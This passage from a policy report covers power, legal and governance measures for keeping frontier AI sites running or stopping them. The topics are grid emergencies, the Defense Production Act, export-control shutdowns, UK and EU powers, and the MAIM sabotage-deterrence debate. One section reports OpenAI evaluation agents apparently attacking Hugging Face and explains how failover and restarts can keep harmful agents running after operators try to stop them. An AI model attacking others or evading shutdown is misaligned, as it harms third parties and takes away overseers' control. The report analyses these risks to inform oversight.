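The case for cutting training first is easy to see with numbers. Texas regulators' discussions commonly assume that 1,000 MW can supply about 250,000 homes at peak demand, a figure that also appears in Webb (2026), in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. Abilene's 824 MW would therefore supply about 206,000 homes. Shutting the site down would cost its users about $0.9 million an hour in idle chips:

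$900,000 ÷ 206,000 homes ≈ $4.40 per home per hour

Most families would probably pay more than that to keep their heating on in a winter storm. The true cost would be somewhat higher because restarting takes time, but cutting the cooling as well would free more than the 824 MW. The calculation would be very different for a site running models that hospitals need that night.

It is unclear how much of Abilene the mandatory cuts cover. Its first building began operating in 2025, before the cutoff, but the site did not reach full power until late 2026. It also has its own gas generators, so it might be able to disconnect from the grid and continue training.

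### The emergency orders of January 2026

During Winter Storm Fern, the US Department of Energy instead allowed grid operators to order data centres onto their own backup power, which would free grid electricity for other customers without necessarily stopping any computing. An advisory board had recommended something similar in 2024, according to the EIS Council (2024), a group that works on the security of electricity supply.

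The Department of Energy issued the first order, for Texas, on 24 January. Two days later it issued similar orders for Duke Energy in the Carolinas and for PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. The department's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Secure Texas Grid* (2026) estimated that the United States had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation at data centres and other large sites.

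PJM could use the generators only as a last resort, just before or during a level 3 alert. The order exempted generators serving a critical need at places such as defence sites, hospitals, emergency call centres, waterworks and gas pipelines. The Department of Energy later extended the order to 2 February, according to its *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026).

Neither PJM nor ERCOT asked data centres to start their generators during that storm or immediately afterwards, according to Bisnow's *US Lets Grids Tap Data Centers for Power*, so the orders don't show how well the generators would have worked. The orders might also have been less useful at AI sites, since Americans for Responsible Innovation says most of these have only short-term backup power. Without enough generators, a training site would have to reduce its computing to help the grid.

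One objection to the orders is that they put grid reliability ahead of air-pollution rules and could expose nearby communities to dangerous diesel fumes (Wittenberg, 2026, *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*). ERCOT (2026) said the Texas order applied even if the generators exceeded their federal environmental permits. Inference sites could also run short of backup fuel. A site that has 48 hours of diesel and burns 36 hours' worth to help the grid has only 12 hours left if the storm then brings down its own power line. Operators would need a plan for refuelling on icy roads.

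### When data centres disconnect by themselves

Data centres can also cause trouble for a grid by disconnecting without being asked. On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load in Northern Virginia left the grid almost simultaneously. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains how it happened.

A device that protects a power line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Automatic switches disconnected the line and then repeatedly reconnected it, because many faults, such as a branch touching a wire, clear by themselves. This fault did not clear, so each reconnection caused another short circuit. The area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

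The data centres' batteries could easily cover dips that short. But many sites also had controls that, after three dips within a minute, moved the site to backup power and kept it there until someone switched it back by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand disconnected together and did not return for hours. The line's switches and the data centres' controls had both worked as designed. NERC learned about these controls only by talking to the owners afterwards.

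NERC found no serious harm to the grid, but warned that operators had historically planned for the sudden loss of large power stations, not customers on this scale. When customers disconnect, frequency and voltage rise, and operators have to reduce generation quickly. In 2025 NERC's chief engineer compared losses of this size to a large nuclear plant, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

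A much larger event followed in the same area on 22 July 2026. A wire came loose from its fitting, apparently because someone had tightened the bolts badly, and about 3,800 MW of demand switched to backup power. PJM reports that 2,970 MW switched first, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 MW to switch. The feedback resembled the one in Spain, except that the equipment that disconnected to protect itself belonged to customers instead of generators.

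There was no blackout. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that frequency rose to 60.092 Hz and that PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, when the rules allow 30. Most of the evidence is preliminary, and neither account identifies a frontier training site among the data centres. But a single loose wire removed more than twice as much demand as the 2024 fault, which makes it harder to plan for "the loss of any one large element" by looking only at the grid's own equipment.

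The American Security Project describes a deliberate version, in which hackers switch computing jobs on and off to suddenly change a site's demand by more than 100 MW. That is far less than the accidental losses in Virginia, so hackers would probably need to control several large sites to threaten a well-run grid.

Regulators now want data centres to "ride through" brief grid disturbances by staying connected. Texas adopted such a rule on 9 July 2026 for sites that ERCOT approved to start using power on or after 15 November 2025. Sites that trip offline could be ordered to disconnect. A cryptocurrency trade group told Webb that compliance would cost its members $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt. At that price, a site of Abilene's size would pay $412 million to $824 million, or at most about 3% of what the cluster cost. The group has an interest in emphasizing the expense, and some data-centre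 owners dispute ERCOT's authority to set the rule.

The federal government is moving more slowly. On 16 July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit its first enforceable standards for such loads by 31 December. The standards will cover connection requirements and technical data. PJM expects ride-through rules in 2027.

NERC's draft rules could also help governments find training clusters. They define a "computational load site" partly by its use for AI training or deployment, and would require owners and operators to register sites of at least 50 MW that connect at high voltage. A frontier training cluster on the grid would almost certainly qualify. The register could give officials the name of a company responsible for each site, which the critical-infrastructure regimes often don't make public, but it would not show which model was training there or where the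 weights were.

### What critical status would change

Designating AI sites as critical infrastructure would not automatically keep their power on. The Texas exceptions depend on categories in state law, so a new federal sector would not by itself qualify a training site for one. In Britain, critical status currently gives a site no priority for power. NESO found that electricity companies' licences generally forbid them to favour one customer over another, and that the companies do not know which customers are critical. British data centres have had critical status since 2024, but they would apparently have to wait for power like other customers.

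Officials could still interpret exemptions generously. The PJM order exempted generators serving a critical need at defence sites and "other similar facilities". A data-centre owner with military customers could argue that the exemption covered its campus. If officials agreed, they might also protect an unrelated training run in the next building.

Exempting AI sites from emergency power cuts would shift those cuts to other customers. Suppose a grid is 2,000 MW short and AI sites are using 3,000 MW. Cutting two thirds of the AI load would close the gap. If every AI site were exempt, operators would have to cut 2,000 MW from other customers, which is the demand of about 500,000 homes at the Texas rate of about 250 homes per MW.

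Existing exemptions from power cuts mostly protect services whose loss would endanger people, such as hospitals, or make the shortage worse. Gas pipelines are in the second group because cutting their power can leave power stations without fuel. Interrupting a training run does neither. Supporters of the run could argue that falling behind a foreign rival endangers the country. That might be a serious argument in a shortage lasting months, but it is hard to believe when a run stops overnight and resumes from its checkpoint the next day.

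Keeping inference running for essential users is much more important than continuing training, but a utility cannot separate the two on a shared site. It can only cut the power, whereas the operator can choose which jobs to stop. A sensible rule would require the site to reduce its demand by a certain amount within, say, ten minutes, and let the operator decide how. That would usually give the software time to save a checkpoint. The operator would have to agree the order of cuts with its customers beforehand, since a hospital and a rival developer may both be renting machines in the same hall.

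Even a site that only trains models should keep a small protected power supply for its locks, cameras and alarms, and for the pumps that prevent damage to hot chips as they shut down. These systems need far less power than the chips, just as Heathrow's runway systems needed less than its terminals. Cutting all power to a site without this protected supply might save a few more homes from a blackout, but it could also let a thief steal the weights undetected.

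## Government plans and powers to keep AI sites running or shut them down

Continuity planners first decide which functions must survive a disaster, then work out which buildings and machines those functions need. An agency may be able to lose a large office for a month without much harm but need a small server room back by the evening.

### Essential functions and AI

In a 2017 directive, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) set out eight National Essential Functions. They include preserving constitutional government, defending the country, stabilizing the economy and meeting national needs for health, safety and welfare. Each agency identifies which of its tasks support these functions. Agencies must continue the most important tasks without a break or resume them within 12 hours, and be able to sustain them for up to 30 days. President Trump ordered a review of continuity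 policy in March 2025, so some details may have changed.

Neither training nor inference is on the list. That means little by itself, because power stations and telephones aren't on it either. The functions are aims, and planners have to trace what each one depends on. Suppose a federal hospital uses a frontier model to sort incoming patients by urgency. The planners' chain might look like this:

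1. The essential function is providing for the nation's health.
2. The task is to sort patients within minutes of arrival.
3. If the model fails, nurses can do the sorting by hand for two days before they fall behind.
4. After that, the hospital needs a working copy of an approved model, enough chips to run it and a network connection.

The recovery time objective for the model is therefore two days. A training cluster appears nowhere in the chain.

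Training fits better under a second list, the 55 National Critical Functions that CISA published in 2019, which include research and development and the supply of information technology products and services. Training a frontier model is plainly research and development. But one developer's training run is a small part of the whole country's research and development, so losing it would hardly stop that function.

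The best public clue to how much the government depends on inference comes from the Pentagon, which decided in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over their permitted uses. Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that Anthropic was to keep serving the military during a six-month transition. That length may reflect contracts more than technical need. Still, if a planned replacement takes close to six months, an agency can meet a 12-hour target only if it already has a second model tested and ready.

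### What the National Resilience Strategy provides

The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, is a general plan for withstanding disruption. It mentions AI twice. In his foreword, President Trump says his administration is speeding up the AI build-out. A later passage lists American AI among technologies that could make other systems more resilient. The strategy doesn't mention data centres or model weights, and it sets no recovery time for any system.

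Some of its general aims could still reach AI sites:

- Companies should deal with single points of failure. A training site that depends on one transformer has such a point.
- The country should deny adversaries the know-how behind its advanced technologies. This is the nearest the strategy comes to protecting weights, although a thief can copy weights without learning how to make them.
- Officials should describe the public and private assets that the nation could call on in an emergency. Such an inventory could include computing clusters.
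- Governments should use exercises and simulations to improve their plans for catastrophic incidents.

The strategy sets no budget, deadline or responsible agency for any of these aims. Officials could cite it to justify protecting a training site, but the site's owner could not use it to demand help.

The strategy also keeps the federal role small. Washington should concentrate on events that "no state can manage alone" or that no company can coordinate on its own. The simultaneous loss of several large inference sites would probably qualify, but a fire at Abilene probably would not, since Texas has its own firefighters and the developer can resume from a checkpoint.

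The strategy's advice that officials base their estimates on realistic assessments and avoid "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios" is sensible for spending public money but awkward for AI planning. When the strategy came out, many people would have considered an attack by AI agents on another company speculative, but one happened the following month.

The European Commission's Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025 has a similar gap. Like the American system, it starts from essential services. Its headline measures include minimum preparedness requirements for services such as hospitals, transport and telecommunications, more stockpiling, regular EU-wide exercises, and advice that households keep 72 hours of supplies. None of the headline measures is specifically about training clusters or weight stores, though a hospital's preparedness plan could cover the AI it uses.

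### Keeping a site running

In an emergency, a government may want to keep an AI site running, decide who uses the site's chips, decide who holds the model weights, or stop a model from running. Each of these aims needs a different legal power.

The main American tool for keeping AI sites running is the Defense Production Act, signed in 1950 amid Korean War supply concerns. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I lets the President require companies to accept and prioritise federal contracts when national defence needs it. Title III provides financial incentives to expand supply. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, so designating AI sites as critical infrastructure would make it easier to justify orders to support them.

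If officials wanted a replacement transformer for an AI site, a priority order would work roughly as follows:

1. A federal agency, or a contractor acting for it, places an order that carries a priority rating.
2. The manufacturer has to accept the order unless an exception applies.
3. The manufacturer fills it ahead of any unrated order that gets in its way.
4. The manufacturer passes the rating on to its own suppliers, such as the steel mill.
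5. The law protects the manufacturer from claims by customers whose orders arrive late.

This moves one customer to the front of the queue without producing any more transformers, so if the next one was meant for a town's substation, the town has to wait longer.

There are good precedents for using the Act to keep power flowing. The Associated Press's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reports that the Clinton and Bush administrations used it to make electricity and gas shippers keep supplying California's utilities. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, officials used it to prioritize repairs to electrical systems in Puerto Rico. Sofi's *The Political Constraint on America’s Data-Center Power Buildout* (2026) notes that President Trump made two determinations under the Act in April 2026, one on grid infrastructure and one on large-scale energy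 infrastructure. These could eventually shorten the wait for equipment that AI sites need, but they concern the grid as a whole.

All but a few sections of the Defense Production Act were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A Senate Appropriations Committee draft (2026) of the autumn's stopgap funding law included an extension. The National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that President Trump signed that law on 2 September and that its funding lasts until 11 December. If the Act's extension ends on the same day, most of its powers will lapse then unless Congress renews them.

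### Directing computing power and taking weights

Officials came close to using the Act against an AI developer in February 2026. Lawfare reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic did not want the military to use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use but wanted no such limits in the contract.

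It is unclear whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to agree. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were part of its regular terms, and that a model without safeguards was a product it didn't sell. The government could have answered that it wanted the same model as everybody else, and that a private company's usage policy can't override national defence. Joel Dodge, an industrial policy lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told the Associated Press that nobody had ever used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service.

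The courts never had to decide, because the administration apparently dropped the threat and instead labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. That label kept the company out of military work but gave the government no control over its chips or weights. Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026) confirms that the Pentagon did not invoke the Act.

In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to require AI developers to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. Knowing what a model can do is useful in an emergency, but that information doesn't itself keep a site running or shut it down.

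Title I also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities. This would be the natural power to use if officials wanted one developer to lend a cluster to a rival, or every large site to serve hospitals first. The law firm Jones Walker describes the allocation power as "largely untested since the Korean War". Officials have also reportedly considered using emergency powers over the chip supplier Nvidia. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* relays a Washington Post report that the law they considered doesn't let a president change a company's personnel, though one official thought it could force Nvidia to shift production.

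Taking custody of weights would be harder to justify legally. The original Act included a title that let the government requisition property, but Congress let it lapse decades ago. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even in wartime. A president who wanted a developer's weights would therefore need a different statute or the developer's consent. Buying a licensed copy would be much simpler.

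### Ordering a model offline

The American government has caused frontier models to go offline once, through export controls. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026 to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees. It disabled both models for every customer that day. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* identifies the sender as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

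CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic chose one to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the directive was the first known American use of export controls of this kind. DW reported that the government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later.

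Export controls are poorly suited to shutting down AI in an emergency. They restrict who may access a technology, so in June the weights stayed where they were, and the directive did not require Anthropic to stop training other models. A similar order could also do harm if an AI system were out of control, because it might cut off access for foreign engineers who knew how to stop it.

The government's reasons are also in dispute. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, but that officials seemed worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the one demonstration it had seen revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic has a stake in the dispute, but outsiders cannot check the government's reasons without knowing what they were.

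Officials can also ask companies to restrict a model without ordering them to. According to DW, the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. Officials can also intervene in a site's electricity supply. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes an October 2026 order that lets a power distributor move large customers to backup supplies. But that authority exists to protect the grid, and a site with its own turbines could keep computing.

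### British and European powers

British ministers have a much broader emergency power. Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Ministers must believe that the need is urgent and existing law is inadequate, and the measures must be proportionate. The regulations can provide for requisitioning or destroying property, with or without compensation, so ministers could in principle use them to keep a data centre running, transfer it to the state or shut it down.

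The safeguards are mostly time limits. Emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. A stalled training run would fall far short of the threshold for using these powers. An inference failure that disabled hospitals might meet it, as might AI agents disrupting communications. Ministers' power to requisition model weights is less certain, because English courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat information as property. British governments have never used Part 2, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so no court has considered these questions.

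The EU's AI Act resembles product safety law. If a general-purpose model poses a serious systemic risk, the European Commission can ask its developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026, and there is no public record of it restricting a frontier model.

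A market restriction has two limits in an emergency. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, although the developer can cut off a model on its own servers. The Act also mostly excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it gives the Commission no clear way to halt a dangerous training run.

| What a government may want | Main legal power | Record with AI companies |
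|---|---|---|
| Keep a site running | US Defense Production Act | Orders for energy supplies and grid equipment, none publicly aimed at an AI site |
| Direct a developer's services or chips | US Defense Production Act | Threatened in February 2026, not invoked |
| Learn about a model | US Defense Production Act | Invoked in 2023, repealed in 2025 |
| Take custody of weights | No clear US statute, possibly the UK's 2004 Act | Untested |
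| Take a model offline | US export controls | Two models offline for about three weeks in 2026 |
| Withdraw a model from sale | EU AI Act | No public use |
| Any of these, for up to 30 days | UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Never used on anybody |

### When the AI system is doing the harm

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents, which had been taking part in a security evaluation, were probably responsible, and it moved to contain them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

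Most continuity measures assume that the interrupted work is worth resuming. If the work is the problem, the same measures can prolong it:

| Measure | After a fire | When AI agents are doing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic restart | Saves hours of computing | May restart agents that operators have just stopped |
| Failover to another site | Keeps users connected | Spreads the harmful work to a second site |
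| Latest checkpoint | Loses the least work | May contain the behaviour that caused the harm |
| Extra copies of the weights | Prevent permanent loss | Give operators more places to find and lock |
| Quick replacement of servers | Shortens the outage | May erase records that investigators need |

The order of the steps also matters. Suppose a developer is running harmful agents at three sites, and failover software needs three minutes to move work away from a site that stops responding. If operators shut the sites down 15 minutes apart, the first site's agents restart at the other two within three minutes, as far as capacity allows. After the second shutdown they move to the third site, and some of them keep running until it shuts down, half an hour after the first. If operators switch off failover first, about a third of the original agents stop permanently at each shutdown.

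Cutting the power therefore isn't enough to shut down a site built to survive outages. Operators need a stop command that the automatic systems can distinguish from a fault, and a rule about who may lift it. They should lock the suspect weights rather than delete them, because investigators may need to study the model and deletion can't be reversed if the suspicion proves wrong.

As with undetected chip faults, the developer has to return to a checkpoint from before the problem began. If a harmful tendency appeared ten days before anyone noticed it, the developer would lose about $210 million of work at Abilene. The developer might also not know when the tendency began.

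Essential users need a different model as their backup, because a second copy of the same model would have the same faults. During the June shutdown, Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so customers who had already tested one of them could switch. Another developer's model would be a safer backup, since models from the same developer may share a fault.

After the July attack, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Another incident occurred during a training run on 20 September, and OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any inference that lets them use tools.

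OpenAI made these decisions itself, and there is no public sign that any government ordered them. The pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop valuable work without being forced to. But OpenAI identified its agents as the likely cause of the July attack only a week after it ended, so no pause, voluntary or compulsory, could have limited the damage without faster detection.

A developer may also wait too long to halt because it would bear only part of the damage, which is also why it may underspend on security. Suppose a two-day halt costs $43 million, the cost of idling Abilene for 48 hours, and would prevent $1 billion of damage if the suspicion is correct. The halt is worthwhile for society if the chance of that damage is above 4.3%. If the developer would bear only $200 million of the damage, the halt is worthwhile for the developer only if the chance is above about 22%. Fear of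 lawsuits, regulation and a ruined reputation would lower the developer's threshold, and perhaps explains why OpenAI did stop. These numbers are invented apart from the cost of the chips, but the gap between the two thresholds is the main economic reason to let somebody outside the company order a stop.

### Who would act in Washington

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is the obvious coordinator. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its other leaders as the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The task force reports to the President and his chief of staff. It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House's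 AI task force gets to work* (2026).

So far the group's job is to study and recommend. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that it will review how agencies learn of AI breaches and other failures, and how the government could respond better, including with its existing authority. The charter also raises the question of whether AI laboratories should be legally required to report such incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group's 120-day deadline to report would fall in February 2027. If AI agents attacked another company before then, officials might first hear about it from the victim, as the public did in July.

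The reported charter covers risks that AI poses to energy, finance, transport, water and other services. Neither report mentions fires, power failures or attacks at AI sites, though the group could presumably consider them.

CISA has had little visible role in this work. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found no sign of the agency in the project in early October. A month later, Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that CISA was still missing from public discussion, and that experts thought its absence could cause the group to stumble in its dealings with infrastructure operators. CISA may be more involved than is publicly known, since the task force will work with the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. But CISA's staff already know the people who run power and water systems, while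 a new White House group would have to build those relationships during a crisis.

CISA also has less to offer than it used to. McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, reports that in August CISA dropped six types of free security assessment for infrastructure operators, calling them redundant. A critical-infrastructure designation mainly provides free help, so each cut makes designation less useful to an AI site. The White House has proposed a 2027 budget of $2.49 billion for CISA, $386 million (about 13%) below the 2025 level. James Lewis, a former cyber policy official, told McKay that the agency was no longer functional. That seems too strong, since CISA is still publishing strategies and hiring hundreds of people, but its ability to take on a new kind of site must be limited.

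CISA's new recruits will mostly be generalists. Acting director Nick Andersen wants people who can "pivot from day to day" (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). Generalists can still help AI sites by spotting an unprotected transformer or an untested generator, though they probably wouldn't spot a weakness in how a developer stores its weights.

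A 2015 law protects companies from some legal risks when they share cyber threat data with the government and each other. It has lapsed twice since the autumn of 2025, and Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Congress extended it only to early December 2026. Industry groups say the Gold Eagle clearinghouse depends on the law. If it lapsed during an incident, a company's lawyers might want to review each warning before the company shared it.

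### Exercises and the link to China

Officials have practised for some AI emergencies. In June and September 2024, CISA held two tabletop exercises with AI companies and other agencies to talk through imagined incidents. It used the results in a January 2025 playbook on sharing information about AI security incidents. According to Davis Polk's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed further measures: an AI threat-sharing centre led by the Department of Homeland Security, incident response standards, and an update to CISA's general response playbook.

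Those exercises were about cybersecurity, and there is no public account of officials rehearsing the loss of a frontier training site or an order to stop a model that hospitals use. Rehearsing a shutdown order would be especially useful, because people would have to settle who can give the order, who can check it is genuine, and which users get a warning. Heathrow's managers knew that switching power supplies would take half a day and apparently never practised it. Nobody outside the developers knows how long it would take to stop a frontier model everywhere.

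An incident could also cross borders. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. In a case like the July attack, the US government could use it to tell China that an American company's agents had caused the damage by accident. The message wouldn't stop the agents, and the government would first have to know whose agents they were, which took OpenAI nine days in July.

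### How much power the state should have

The case for a stronger state role rests partly on the difference between the developer's losses and everyone else's, and partly on the need for coordination. A company can pause its own training run, but it can't make a rival lend chips to a hospital or move an electrical transformer up the queue. It can also end its voluntary restraint whenever it likes. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) describes the administration's approach as "self-policing" by the companies. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the task force lacks a durable strategy backed by congressional authority.

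Critics of such powers point mainly to how presidents have used them. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have kept expanding their definition of national defence, turning a law for wartime mobilization into a general tool of economic intervention. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the threat against Anthropic an overstep that would warn other companies what might happen to them. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, also objects, saying in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) that Congress did not pass the Act so that officials could "extort American companies".

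Officials might also use a strong emergency power to keep a system running despite doubts about its safety. In February the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on a model, and Clayton, who would advise the President in an AI emergency, has said that "the risk of not being first is high". The government could therefore overrule a cautious company that wanted to shut its system down, using a law whose supporters usually imagine it stopping reckless companies.

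Most of these objections concern broad discretion and are much weaker against a narrow power to order a temporary stop. Hours after receiving the June directive, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In response to the February dispute, the Lawfare commentator argued that Congress should set the rules for military AI, and Representative Sam Liccardo proposed a ban on retaliation against AI suppliers.

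A stop order is most useful in the first hours of an incident, but the technical facts take longer to establish. In July, it took over a week to determine whose agents were responsible. Congress could allow a stop of two or three days on reasonable suspicion, after which the order would lapse unless officials showed their evidence to a court. The British seven-day limit works on the same principle. The government could repay the roughly $43 million that a mistaken two-day halt at Abilene would cost, but a mistaken halt to inference could harm patients. An order against a deployed model should therefore require either stronger evidence or a tested fallback for essential users.

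This reasoning doesn't justify the state taking custody of model weights. Locking the weights where they are would stop the model just as well, and the state would need a copy only if the developer had collapsed or refused to cooperate. Transferring them would add a risk of theft to the emergency unless the receiving agency could protect them at least as well as the developer.

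## Whether better-protected sites make a crisis between states safer

Operators generally want their sites to survive an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival great powers may be safer if each can disable the other's most advanced AI projects. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither Cold War superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

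### The argument for staying vulnerable

The argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It goes roughly like this:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate its rivals, perhaps even by neutralizing their nuclear weapons. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too.
2. Rivals can't rely on promises of peaceful use, so they will treat such a project as a threat to their survival.
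3. They can see the project coming, because it needs enormous sites and its developers are easy to spy on.
4. They can disable it by hacking or, if necessary, by bombing.
5. Every state knows this, so it expects a bid for dominance to fail and has good reason not to make one.

Under MAIM, rivals would disable a project before it succeeded, whereas MAD threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation without human researchers. States would begin with limited sabotage and escalate only if the project continued. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes energy infrastructure as well as computing among the possible targets.

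Planners should therefore put large training sites far from cities, so that a strike would kill few civilians and be less likely to start a wider war. They should also leave the sites open to limited sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare this restraint to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed exposed to the other's weapons.

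The advice against hardening is difficult to follow consistently, because ordinary continuity planning also makes sabotage less effective. A spare transformer shortens an outage whether a storm or a saboteur caused it, so a rival would have to do more damage to stop a site's training for half a year.

### Can states see enough, and destroy enough?

Jason Ross Arnold's guest commentary for AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), disputes the third premise. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may leave no visible trace. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals. Conversely, a country that stockpiles chips for an ordinary cloud service might appear to be racing for superintelligence.

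Even fairly good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose spies watch 100 projects, four of which are real bids for dominance. They recognize three of the four and wrongly suspect seven of the other 96. They have judged 92 projects correctly, but only three of their ten alarms are justified.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to agree on inspections and to keep discussing which activities they would not tolerate. They also say that in most projections, fully automated research takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to react. Scher and Thiergart find that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, but that most other verification methods need years of research. Hendrycks and Khoja are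 right that MAIM did not create the fear, but a policy of attacking suspicious projects does make a false alarm more dangerous.

Another objection is that sabotage may only delay a project. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a state can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere. The model's weights, or a recent checkpoint, may survive at another site. A delay matters more when the lead is small, and Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. A new cluster takes well over a year to build, so destroying a developer's only one could more than erase that lead. A developer with a second site, however, might lose only days.

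Destroying a site after training has finished does even less damage to the model. It could still slow the work of AI systems doing research, because running many of them would take a large number of chips.

The number of targets also matters. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, answers that few frontier data centres currently exist and suggests that states might agree to keep their computing centralized. The fourth premise is therefore plausible today, but whether it remains so depends on how companies train their models. Google has already tested training across four distant regions, though only with a small model.

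A more basic doubt is whether the threat would change any state's behaviour. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might race anyway, but argue that the threat could still push those states towards less dangerous methods, make them spend money on defence, and expose their intentions if they refused to negotiate.

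### The danger of escalation

Wildeford and Delaney think fear of war could deter a state from sabotaging a rival's AI project. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and so never carry out the threat of sabotage that MAIM depends on.

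Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the risk of escalation comes from the race itself, and that agreed steps, starting with minor sabotage, would make escalation easier to control. In the same essay, they argue that deterrence can work without a precise red line, citing American nuclear threats and the fact that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. If those threats protect the grid, they might also protect a large AI site. The example supports their view that vague threats can deter, but weakens their claim that rivals would be willing to sabotage American AI.

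### The case for hardening

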